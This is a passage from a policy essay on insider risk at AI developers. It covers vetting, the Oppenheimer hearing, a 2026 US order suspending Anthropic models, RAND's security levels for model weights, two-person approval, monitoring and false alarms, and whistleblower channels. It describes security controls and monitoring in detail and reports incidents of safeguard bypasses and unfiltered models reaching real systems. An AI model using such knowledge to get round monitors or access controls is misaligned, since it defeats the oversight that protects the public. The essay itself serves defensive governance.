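Vetting therefore seems worth doing for a small group, but a company also needs rules that stop a vetted person from acting alone, and logs of what people do with their access. Ding's case suggests that repeated checks are more useful than a long investigation at hiring, since he had been at Google for about three years when he began discussing a job in China. If Google had made him declare outside work every year, he would have had to reveal the discussions or lie about them, and a lie would have been a clear reason to remove his access.

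### The Oppenheimer hearing

A vetting system can also remove the wrong person. The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which put them at odds with Commissioner Lewis Strauss.

In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. In December the Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss chaired by then, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a letter of charges. He contested the charges instead of resigning.

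Most of the charges against J. Robert Oppenheimer concerned his friendships with Communists in the 1930s and 1940s, which the government had known about for years. The most serious was that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. The government also charged him with opposing the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former Army secretary, chaired it. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. Before the hearing, the board spent a week reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, could not see those files. He had no clearance, so he had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. The FBI was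 tapping Oppenheimer's phone and telling Strauss what Oppenheimer and his lawyers planned to say.

Robb surprised Oppenheimer with a transcript of the 1943 interview, and Oppenheimer admitted that he had told a "cock-and-bull story". This was real evidence against him, but other evidence was much weaker. For example, the physicist Edward Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands.

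All three members of the board found that Oppenheimer was loyal. Gray and Morgan still voted against restoring his clearance, partly because they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. Evans dissented because the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 knowing most of the same facts.

The commission's general manager then sent the commissioners his own, harsher assessment, which the defence never saw. On 29 June, the day before Oppenheimer's clearance was due to expire, they voted four to one against him, with the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting. The majority, which included Strauss, cited Oppenheimer's character and associations and no longer cited his advice about the bomb.

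In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She did so because the commission had followed a flawed process that broke its own rules.

The lie about Chevalier might have justified a refusal under fair rules. But Strauss helped bring the case, chose the judges and voted on the result. The charges also treated policy advice as a security risk. An AI executive could similarly cut off an evaluator's access to test results, citing an old friendship, because she opposes releasing a model. A developer can guard against this by prohibiting the removal of anyone's access for advice given at work, and by barring anyone who brought a case from deciding it.

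### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government cut off many insiders at once without examining any of them individually. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its two most advanced models. Mythos 5 had powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was a version for general release with those abilities blocked. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

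Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for all its customers.

The letter gave few specifics. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find.

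The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted the department already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

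On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, from the controls on Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW adds that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

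The order therefore affected foreign employees for two weeks with Mythos 5 and 18 days with Fable 5. Nobody accused them of anything, and none had a hearing. The government worried about where the models might end up, so the episode isn't evidence that Anthropic's foreign staff were unreliable. Under the Human Reliability Program, by contrast, a supervisor needs a reason to remove a particular person, who can then appeal.

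### Whether nationality should decide

The letter revived a long-running dispute. Khawam and Schnabel describe a report in *The Information* that US officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but that the industry had talked them out of it.

Supporters of tighter restrictions say a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that an insider could find out what a company is working on and who its partners are, Mint reports. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compares AI developers to private nuclear facilities and argues that rival intelligence services already target them. A foreign government can also pressure its citizens working abroad, especially if they have family at home, and Chinese law requires citizens to assist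 the state's intelligence work.

The nuclear comparison supports restricting access by citizenship. Everyone in the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program needs a Q clearance, which only American citizens can hold, so the department has long excluded foreigners, even those with good records.

Opponents mostly argue that AI companies would lose too many researchers under the same rule. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. They also report that 38% of the researchers who published at major AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Researchers whom American companies turned away could join competitors in China, which actively recruits them.

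These figures exaggerate how many people a ban would exclude, because many of those researchers are now American citizens or permanent residents. Export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, is a permanent resident, so the rules would not have kept him away from the company's models. A nationality rule would not have stopped Ames either. A review of contacts and finances applies to citizens too, and it can clear someone from China who has no worrying ties there.

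The law partly decides who may have access. The US government treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company can apply for a licence for each person, but it must keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to receive military technical data. Khawam and Schnabel accept that a company may therefore have to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but they would still let those employees use the models in other work.

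Companies can also break the law by excluding too many people. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, accusing it of using export rules as a pretext for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. Those rules treat both groups like citizens. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

As a general rule, it seems better for companies to review people individually and exclude them by nationality only when a licence refusal forces them to. The case for individual review is weaker at the highest tier of access. A foreign intelligence service could threaten an employee's parents without leaving a trace in the employee's contacts or finances, and only a few people need to be able to move the weights. If a company restricts those jobs because of this risk, it should consider where a person's close relatives live, since a naturalised citizen may be as exposed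 as a foreigner.

### California's background-report law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act makes thorough vetting harder for companies based there. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer them a copy of the report. These requirements do not apply if the employer already suspects the person of misconduct, so they mainly affect routine checks.

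Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the Act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A real spy who read a counterintelligence report might learn how investigators discovered a contact. But background checks also contain errors, and someone confused with a sanctioned official of the same name can correct the mistake only if they know about it.

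Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the findings to itself and send the company only a recommendation. They also propose that Congress override the state's procedural rules for a few defined jobs and leave the rest of the law in place.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) could make government checks possible. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October 2026, to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. Under the memorandum, these partnerships "may include" help with vetting, though Khawam and Schnabel treat that help as a pledge. The memorandum also creates no right that a company or employee could enforce.

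Others have proposed similar help. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists wider access to government vetting as one way the government could work with AI companies voluntarily. It rates the voluntary approach as a whole low for security, because companies could choose which measures to adopt. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect AI systems from the most capable foreign attackers, which would include personnel security.

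However, government checks would bring back one of the worst features of the Oppenheimer hearing. An employee could lose her job over a file that neither she nor her lawyer may read, and her employer might not know the reason either. Since 1998, Britain has used security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in some immigration cases. They see the secret evidence and argue for the person, but generally can't discuss the case with that person after reading it. A developer could pay for cleared lawyers to do the same, but they could read the files only if the government agreed.

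### What managers decide and what the oversight body decides

Managers know which jobs need access, and a company with thousands of employees can't send every request to a committee. An oversight body can do more good by setting the rules, settling the few disputed cases and checking how the rules work in practice.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a job needs access | Line manager | Knows the work |
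| What each tier requires | Oversight body, after hearing from the security team | Nobody can write the rules to suit one case |
| Ordinary approvals | Security team | There are too many for a committee |
| Access for executives | Oversight body | Staff can't easily refuse their own boss |
| Emergency suspension | Any manager or the security team | It may have to happen within minutes |
| Permanent removal | Head of security, with written reasons | Someone has to be answerable for it |
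| Appeals | Members of the oversight body who had no part in the case | The accuser should not be the judge |
| Checks for bias | Oversight body, every year | Managers would be marking their own work |

A suspension can become a punishment if nobody ends it. The head of security should have to report each one to the oversight body within 24 hours, and to justify keeping it in place after, say, two weeks. The employee should keep full pay during the suspension. On appeal, the employee should learn as much of the case against them as secrecy allows. The body should be able to order the company to restore access, because the company could ignore a recommendation.

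The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure is more cautious, at least for people who need its clearances. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Actions on the recommendations*, a hearing examiner sends findings and a recommendation to a senior official, who can return the record to the examiner. Giving a senior official the final decision makes sense in an agency that answers to Congress, but in a company that official would usually report to the chief executive, who may have wanted the employee removed.

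To check for bias, the oversight body needs to compare refusal rates as well as read individual files. Suppose a company refuses 6 of 30 Chinese applicants for the middle tier and 5 of 100 others. These refusal rates, 20% and 5%, could reflect prejudice or real differences in foreign ties. The oversight body could take a sample of refused and approved files, remove names and nationalities, and ask a different reviewer to decide each case again. Some files would still reveal where a person comes from, and groups this small can differ by chance, so one year's figures would rarely show whether the company was biased.

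Access decisions can also do harm by appearing biased. In 2018 the US Justice Department began a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. The department ended the campaign in February 2022. The official in charge said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias. A developer that publishes its access criteria and the number of successful appeals would give staff from China some evidence that it judges them individually.

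The oversight body could not overrule a government order like the one of 12 June, but it could decide in advance who takes over the work of employees who suddenly lose access. It could also press for their access to be restored when the order ends.

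## Supervising the use of model weights and evaluation results

After a company gives someone access to model weights or evaluation results, it has to check what they do with that access. The two need different checks. A company can keep every copy of the weights on a few guarded machines and log each time someone accesses them. Evaluation results are harder to track because people remember them and share them in reports, messages and conversation.

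### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five security levels for weights after interviewing about thirty specialists. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The right-hand column lists some measures that concern insiders.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
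|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs; no more access than the job requires |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Logs that nobody can edit; searches for stray copies of the weights |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on the number of people; two-person approval; spot checks on use; screening every six months |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | A day's delay before changes to sensitive code; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
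| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, on a completely isolated network |

RAND's level 2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet level 2 and still have little protection against its own engineers. If a developer says it follows RAND's levels, an oversight body should ask which level it follows.

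At level 3, RAND limits how many people can work with the weights. Up to 100 may run their own programs on them, through a system that lets out very little data. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so restricting the flow of data makes copying them very slow. Up to 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. Everyone else can use the model but can't read its weights.

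Some of the specialists insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND presents its levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a compliance standard. In 2024 it considered level 5 out of reach and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

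### Two approvals and a permanent log

At RAND's level 3, at least two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights. Making a full copy of the weights, for example for a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. At level 4, a proposed change to the protective code must also wait about a day, which gives other engineers time to notice it and object.

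A two-person rule works well against a lone thief, but not against an executive to whom both approvers report. When an executive makes a request, one of the two approvers should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a member of the oversight body's staff. Such requests would be rare, so this would not slow down ordinary work.

RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the second approval for security code. Some developers will still want an exception for emergencies, such as a data centre failing at night. If they allow one, the system should automatically notify the oversight body each time someone uses it.

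The logs need protection too, because security administrators can often change them. RAND proposes a system that accepts new entries but allows no edits, with hardware enforcing this at security level 4. The oversight body should also have its own copy on machines the company doesn't run. The CIA's search of the Senate investigators' drive is a good reason for this.

A log records that someone opened a file but usually not why. Developers can fix this by requiring staff to give a reason for each sensitive action, such as the number of an approved test. Software can then flag every entry without a matching reason, without anyone reading an employee's messages.

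### What developers promised in 2026

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, a standard meant partly to stop people from stealing model weights. In 2025 the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working with a foreign intelligence service. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company wrote that such insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" because stopping them required more security investment than it had achieved.

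Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections. That promise doesn't by itself require protection against sophisticated insiders. But once AI could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the policy says a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. It says the controls should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

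However, Anthropic offers this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. For that stage, the company itself plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders". In February, Anthropic described automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, its programming tool. The blog ai.rud.is (2026), discussing the company's August risk report, notes that after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

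The other large developers' frameworks cited by Delaney and colleagues date from 2025 and are less specific about staff. OpenAI's framework says that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Google DeepMind's framework gives examples of protections for high-stakes internal use, but that passage is about models that undermine human control. Before testing a developer against either statement, an oversight body would need to ask which insiders the statement covers and what access they have.

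Anthropic has also had trouble with people outside its own staff. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that about 50,000 people had access for eleven months to models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

In April 2026 Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was available this way for roughly two weeks without biology filters that could block a request. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web reports that nobody took weights or customer data.

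The company responded quickly, but only after an outsider alerted it. The 50,000 people pose a different kind of problem. Most of them presumably did nothing wrong and did not know that a filter was missing, so checking individuals for suspicious behaviour would not have revealed the problem. Someone would have had to count how many people could reach a model without its usual protections and ask why there were so many.

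### Compartments for test results

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied training methods, not evaluation results, but both spread in much the same way. Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know all of it.

For a biological evaluation, the division might look like this.

| Reader | What they receive | What they do without |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Questions, answers and scores for their own part of the test | The other parts |
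| Engineers repairing the safeguards | The kind of request that got through | The biological details |
| Managers deciding on a release | The conclusion, how certain it is, and the evaluators' advice | The questions and answers |
| Oversight body | Anything it asks for, with an expert to explain it | Copies to take away |

Most readers would see only a summary, and summaries are easy to soften. An evaluator might write that a model "gave substantial help with several difficult steps", and after two rounds of editing the managers might read that it "improved on earlier models". The evaluators should therefore sign the final summary and be free to attach any disagreement. Every few months, the oversight body could choose some summaries at random, compare them with the full results and question the people who ran the tests.

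Compartments can also hide a danger that becomes clear only when someone combines two results. One team may find that a model can plan a complicated laboratory procedure, and another may find that it can get around suppliers' checks on orders. Each team might rate its own finding as a moderate risk. At least one expert therefore needs access to the results in every compartment. A second expert with the same access, on the oversight body's staff, would make it harder for management to conceal the combined danger.

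Anthropic is more open about its own conclusions. It promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can then object if the public version leaves out something important. This helps guard against concealment but increases the risk of a leak. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking, as in the earlier example about committees, the chance that at least one of 200 would leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

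The company can achieve both aims if it separates its conclusions from the details that would help an attacker. Two hundred people can safely know that a model gives real help with a pathogen, and most of them would have good reason to care, but perhaps only ten need to know which questions produced the help.

Stricter compartments quickly become burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe higher levels at which researchers might have to work in isolated rooms and accept limits on their travel and communication. They expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because they affect ordinary conversation. A company could reasonably limit such measures to a handful of biological results.

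People remember what they learned in a compartment after they leave it, so the company should keep a list of the compartments each person has entered. A departing evaluator could then see exactly which subjects they still have to keep secret. After a leak, an investigator could also use the list to narrow down whom to ask, though it shows only who could have leaked the information.

### Classified tests

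Some results will belong to the government. Executive Order 14409 set up classified testing of AI models in the United States, and people normally need a security clearance and a work-related reason to read classified results. The engineer best able to fix a weakness may have no clearance, and a foreign engineer could rarely get one.

The government could write an unclassified summary of what the developer must fix, leaving out how the testers found the problem. If the summary is too vague to act on, an engineer with a security clearance would have to do the repair. Developers would therefore need a few cleared people on their safeguards teams before testers report the first serious finding.

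An oversight body would need cleared members and a cleared expert too. Otherwise it would be in the position of Senator Rockefeller, who heard a secret that nobody could help him assess. If the government agreed, even uncleared members could receive a list of which models had gone through classified tests and when. They could then ask whether the company had waited for the results before releasing a model. Managers should not be able to answer only that the matter is classified, because a cleared member could check.

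### What the oversight body should receive

A small oversight body can't read everything, and a company could hide something by handing over more documents than the body can review. Five kinds of record would cover most of what the body needs.

| Record | How often | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people in each access tier, including contractors and outside evaluators | Monthly | A tier that has grown for no clear reason |
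| Exceptions granted, with who asked, who approved and when each one ends | Weekly | Temporary permissions that never end, or favours for executives |
| Uses of safeguard-free models, with the purpose and the people involved | Monthly | Work outside any approved test |
| Access that nobody has explained | Within a day for weights, monthly otherwise | Theft, misuse or careless records |
| A random sample of logs, which the body draws itself | Every three months | Whether the other four records are accurate |

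Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators several of the same figures. Their list includes approximate counts of staff and contractors in each tier, the number of people who can use models with reduced safety filters, and any breaches of security rules, whether or not the person meant harm. Unlike a regulator that receives only totals, an internal body could also ask for names.

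Each record of a model without safeguards should also include where the model ran and who checked the setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's test environment and left it connected to the internet. A named person who must confirm before each test that the connection is closed is more likely to check it.

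Reviewing the random sample can show that people routinely ignore the rules, but it will rarely catch a single theft. Suppose a system records 10,000 sensitive actions in three months and 50 of them break the rules. A sample of 200 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 50, and a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance. If only one action is improper, a sample of 200 will miss it 98% of the time.

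California's SB 53 already requires developers to report on the risks from their internal use of models every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues write that the law also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They recommend an updated report within 14 days if new evidence undermines a company's earlier case that its internal use is safe.

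The oversight body should read the California report before the company sends it, and should be able to attach its own disagreement. Managers can make honest mistakes in these reports. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report corrected its previous one. A body that had been receiving monthly counts that included contractors would have had a good chance of noticing the missing filters earlier.

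### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 4,000 people can use a company's internal models and four of them misuse that access. The monitoring system flags three of the four, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 3,996, or about 40 people. The security team has about 43 names, and only three of them, about 7%, misused their access.

These numbers are invented, and a real company would not know its own figures, but the result holds for a wide range of them, for the same reason as with the lie-detector tests. If the system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people each month, independently of earlier months, it will flag about 450 of them at least once in a year. At the same rate, a single round of screening 50,000 contractors would produce about 500 false alarms.

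More careful checking helps a great deal. If a human reviewer clears nine out of ten of the innocent people and keeps all three guilty ones, seven people remain and about 43% of them are guilty, so even an employee still flagged after both stages is more likely to be innocent than guilty. The reviewer also has to look at new evidence, such as the schedule of approved tests, because someone who only rereads the log that caused the alarm will tend to repeat the computer's mistake.

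Reducing the number of people with access also reduces false alarms. If only 100 people can reach the weights, a 1% error rate produces about one false alarm per round, which the security team has time to investigate properly. RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights where no employee has any reason to go. Alerts from this decoy should be wrong much less often, although RAND reports that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

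The example also shows why the number of flagged employees is a poor measure of safety. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence in a developer's favour, provided its vetting is thorough. But a company can halve the number by making the system less sensitive, and in this example nearly all the flags removed would be false. An oversight body should ask how many flags were justified, and how many cases came to light in other ways, such as a tip from outside.

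A flag is therefore a good reason to ask someone questions, but a poor one for punishing them. The fourth person in the example was never flagged, so a clean record shouldn't excuse an employee from the normal rules.

### From a flag to the police

Suppose an evaluator's account sends 300 biology questions to a model without safeguards at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and the system finds no matching approved test.

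In the first stage, triage, a security analyst checks the test schedule and the approval records on the same day, preferably before seeing the evaluator's name. If a long test simply ran late, the analyst closes the case and nothing goes into the evaluator's personnel file. Most of the 40 innocent people in the example should be cleared at this stage.

In this case the security team finds nothing in the schedule, so it suspends her access to that model while it investigates. She keeps her email and the rest of her work. How quickly to suspend someone's access depends on what they could still do with it. An engineer who may be copying weights has to lose access within minutes. Suspension helps much less when the concern is what a person already remembers, so the team has more time to ask questions first.

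An inquiry into an employee's actions should go to someone outside her management chain who did not raise the alarm. The investigator tells her which actions need explaining and lets her bring an adviser. Suppose she says that a colleague doubted a result and asked her to repeat the test before a Monday meeting, and that she forgot to file the request. If the colleague confirms this and the questions she ran match those in the earlier test, she gets her access back with a reminder to file requests.

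Suppose an employee's explanation doesn't match the log, and the head of security permanently removes her access. She can appeal to the oversight body and ask for a hearing. Most American employees can lose their jobs without one, so a developer would have to put the right to a hearing in its contracts.

A hearing about computer use can be much fairer than Oppenheimer's. The main evidence is a record of what the evaluator typed, so the company can show it to her without revealing a new secret. If the company wants to hide how the monitoring works, the members can examine that part privately and tell her in general terms what the system flagged. They should base their decision on what she did and how well she explains it, and give no weight to the alarm itself, which in the example is wrong 93% of the time.

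The company shouldn't wait for a hearing if it finds signs of a serious crime. RAND expects developers from level 2 upwards to report severe breaches, suspected or confirmed, to law enforcement. Confronting the person first can go badly, as it did when Google questioned Linwei Ding and he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. If the police ask the company to say nothing for a while, the chair of the oversight body should know, and should ask every few weeks whether the delay is still necessary.

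The head of security would normally decide whether to refer a case to the police. If the suspect is an executive, the flag should go straight to the oversight body's chair, and the body should be able to make the referral itself. Any referral should include the evidence in the suspect's favour, because prosecutors may not know enough about AI testing to recognise an innocent explanation.

### Privacy and trust

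With detailed monitoring, a company learns far more than whether someone is stealing. An employee might mention an illness, a union meeting or a plan to resign when asking an internal model a question. In the past, reading all this took so much work that people had some privacy. When AI can search every log, as Anthropic plans, a curious manager could look into an employee in almost no time, so there needs to be a rule to stop him.

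The rule should limit what the company can use the logs for. Security staff may use them to investigate theft and misuse, but managers should not use them for performance reviews, and nobody should search them to find out who complained to a regulator. The system should log the searches too, so that the oversight body can check who looked up whom. In Britain and the European Union, data protection law also requires workplace monitoring to be proportionate.

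Distrust also weakens security. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues are less likely to mention such behaviour if they think the security team treats every report as an accusation, or if they have seen a friend lose months of work over a false alarm. Among the measures in levels 4 and 5, the specialists RAND interviewed argued most about those that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture.

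Testing employees' integrity, which RAND lists at level 4, seems especially likely to cause resentment. It might be acceptable for the 20 people who can copy weights, if they agree to it before taking the job. For a few thousand ordinary users, the harm from resentment would probably outweigh the benefit of the tests. RAND's advice to tell staff that the company monitors access to the weights is easier to defend, because the warning may deter a thief and staff won't be unpleasantly surprised by the monitoring.

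Deleting logs quickly protects the privacy of honest employees, but investigators may need the logs much later. Google confronted Ding in December 2023, seven months after the last of the uploads at the centre of his trial. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of those uploads. Records of who accessed the weights contain little private information, so a company could reasonably keep them for several years. It could delete the text of ordinary conversations with a model after a few months, unless they are part of an open inquiry.

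## How insiders can report wrongdoing without breaking secrecy

If an evaluator's managers conceal a dangerous test result, she can prove they did so only by showing someone the result, which she has promised never to disclose. That promise keeps the result from terrorists, but it also protects the managers if everyone allowed to see the result works for them.

A secrecy rule makes it harder for insiders to report wrongdoing, even when nobody intended it to. The remedy is to give them someone outside the management chain who may lawfully hear the secret, understands it and can act on it. Intelligence agencies have tried to do this for decades, with mixed results.

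### The American intelligence route

Since 1998, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act has given American intelligence staff a way to take a complaint involving classified information to Congress. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", which, according to ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, generally means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, or violation of a law or executive order. Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity also counts, but a disagreement about policy does not.

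Complaints go first to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside an agency and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. A complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community follows these steps.

1. The employee submits the complaint, normally in writing. Under similar rules for individual agencies, the inspector general must write down a complaint that the employee can only make orally, and a deputy who receives one has seven days to pass it on, according to the copy of the statute on congress.wiki.
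2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees with any comments.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on an inaccurate version, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first notify the Director through the inspector general, and then follow the Director's instructions on how to make contact securely.
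5. The inspector general tells the employee about each of these actions within three days.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days, without anyone disclosing a secret to a person unauthorized to hear it. However, the Director controls both the normal route and the alternative. According to ODNI's summary of the procedure, no court can review what the Director or the inspector general does under these rules.

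### The complaint about the Ukraine call

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president to look into Joe Biden, who was seeking the Democratic nomination to run against him. An intelligence officer who had not been on the call heard about it from colleagues. On 12 August the officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Atkinson found the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August.

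Maguire had until 2 September to send the complaint to Congress, but he withheld it. Because the complaint described a president's conversation, he first asked White House lawyers whether the president could keep it confidential. In an opinion dated 3 September, the Justice Department advised that a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. On that reading, the complaint was not an "urgent concern" and Maguire did not have to forward it.

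The argument had some basis in the statute, which ties urgent concerns to intelligence activities. But the White House was advising on a complaint about the president, and the complaint also mentioned the attorney general, who ran the Justice Department. More than 60 inspectors general later objected that the opinion would discourage others from coming forward.

The officer could not easily go around Maguire, because the officer needed Maguire's instructions to contact the committees directly. Atkinson broke the deadlock on 9 September by telling the committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. The chair of the House committee, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena, and newspapers reported the dispute. The committees read the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the officer had filed it.

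The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. In April Trump dismissed Atkinson, saying he had lost confidence in him. Atkinson said he believed he was dismissed for handling the complaint as the law required. Trump had publicly attacked the officer, and some of his supporters circulated a name they claimed was the officer's.

Congress later closed the main legal gap. A law for the 2022 fiscal year gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. A Director can no longer rely on the Justice Department's view on this, but a president can still dismiss the inspector general.

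Protection against retaliation is also incomplete. Intelligence employees and contractors can ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to review an alleged reprisal once they have exhausted their own agency's process. But *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from the Washington watchdog group POGO, points out that inspectors general cannot force an agency to remedy a reprisal, and that the law has no explicit remedy for someone whose identity is revealed.

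### Britain's staff counsellor

Margaret Thatcher's government created a staff counsellor for the intelligence services in November 1987, while it was trying to stop newspapers from publishing the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former MI5 officer Peter Wright. The first counsellor was Philip Woodfield, a retired senior civil servant. Any member of the services could bring him a concern about their work that they had been unable to resolve with their managers.

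He could see all relevant documents and talk to managers at any level. He could make recommendations to the head of the service or to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and he reported to the prime minister at least once a year. He could not order a service to change anything and had no route to Parliament.

The counsellor later became part of the legal argument for keeping the secrecy law strict. In 1997, David Shayler, who had left MI5 the year before, gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday* and alleged misconduct by the service. Prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1989. He argued that he had acted in the public interest, and that the Act violated his right to free expression if it did not allow that defence.

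In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected both arguments. Lord Bingham's reasoning went roughly as follows.

1. A state may restrict speech to protect national security, but only as far as necessary.
2. The Act does not silence an officer completely. Shayler could have gone to the staff counsellor, the police, the Attorney General or a minister, among others.
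3. If none of them dealt with his concern, he could have asked for permission to tell a wider audience.
4. If the service refused without good reason, he could have asked a court to review the refusal.
5. Because an officer has these alternatives, Parliament may ban unauthorised disclosure without a public interest defence.

A jury convicted Shayler that November, and he received a six-month sentence.

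Most of the argument depends on the second and fourth steps. If the people listed in the second step will not act, an officer has to rely on a court. But he would need permission even to explain the secret to his own lawyer, although the judges expected officials to give that permission in a proper case. The judges also ruled before the trial, without a detailed record of how well the channels worked.

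In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended an independent commissioner with legal powers to investigate such complaints, as well as a public interest defence. Parliament passed a new National Security Act in 2023 without either.

### Why people avoid official channels

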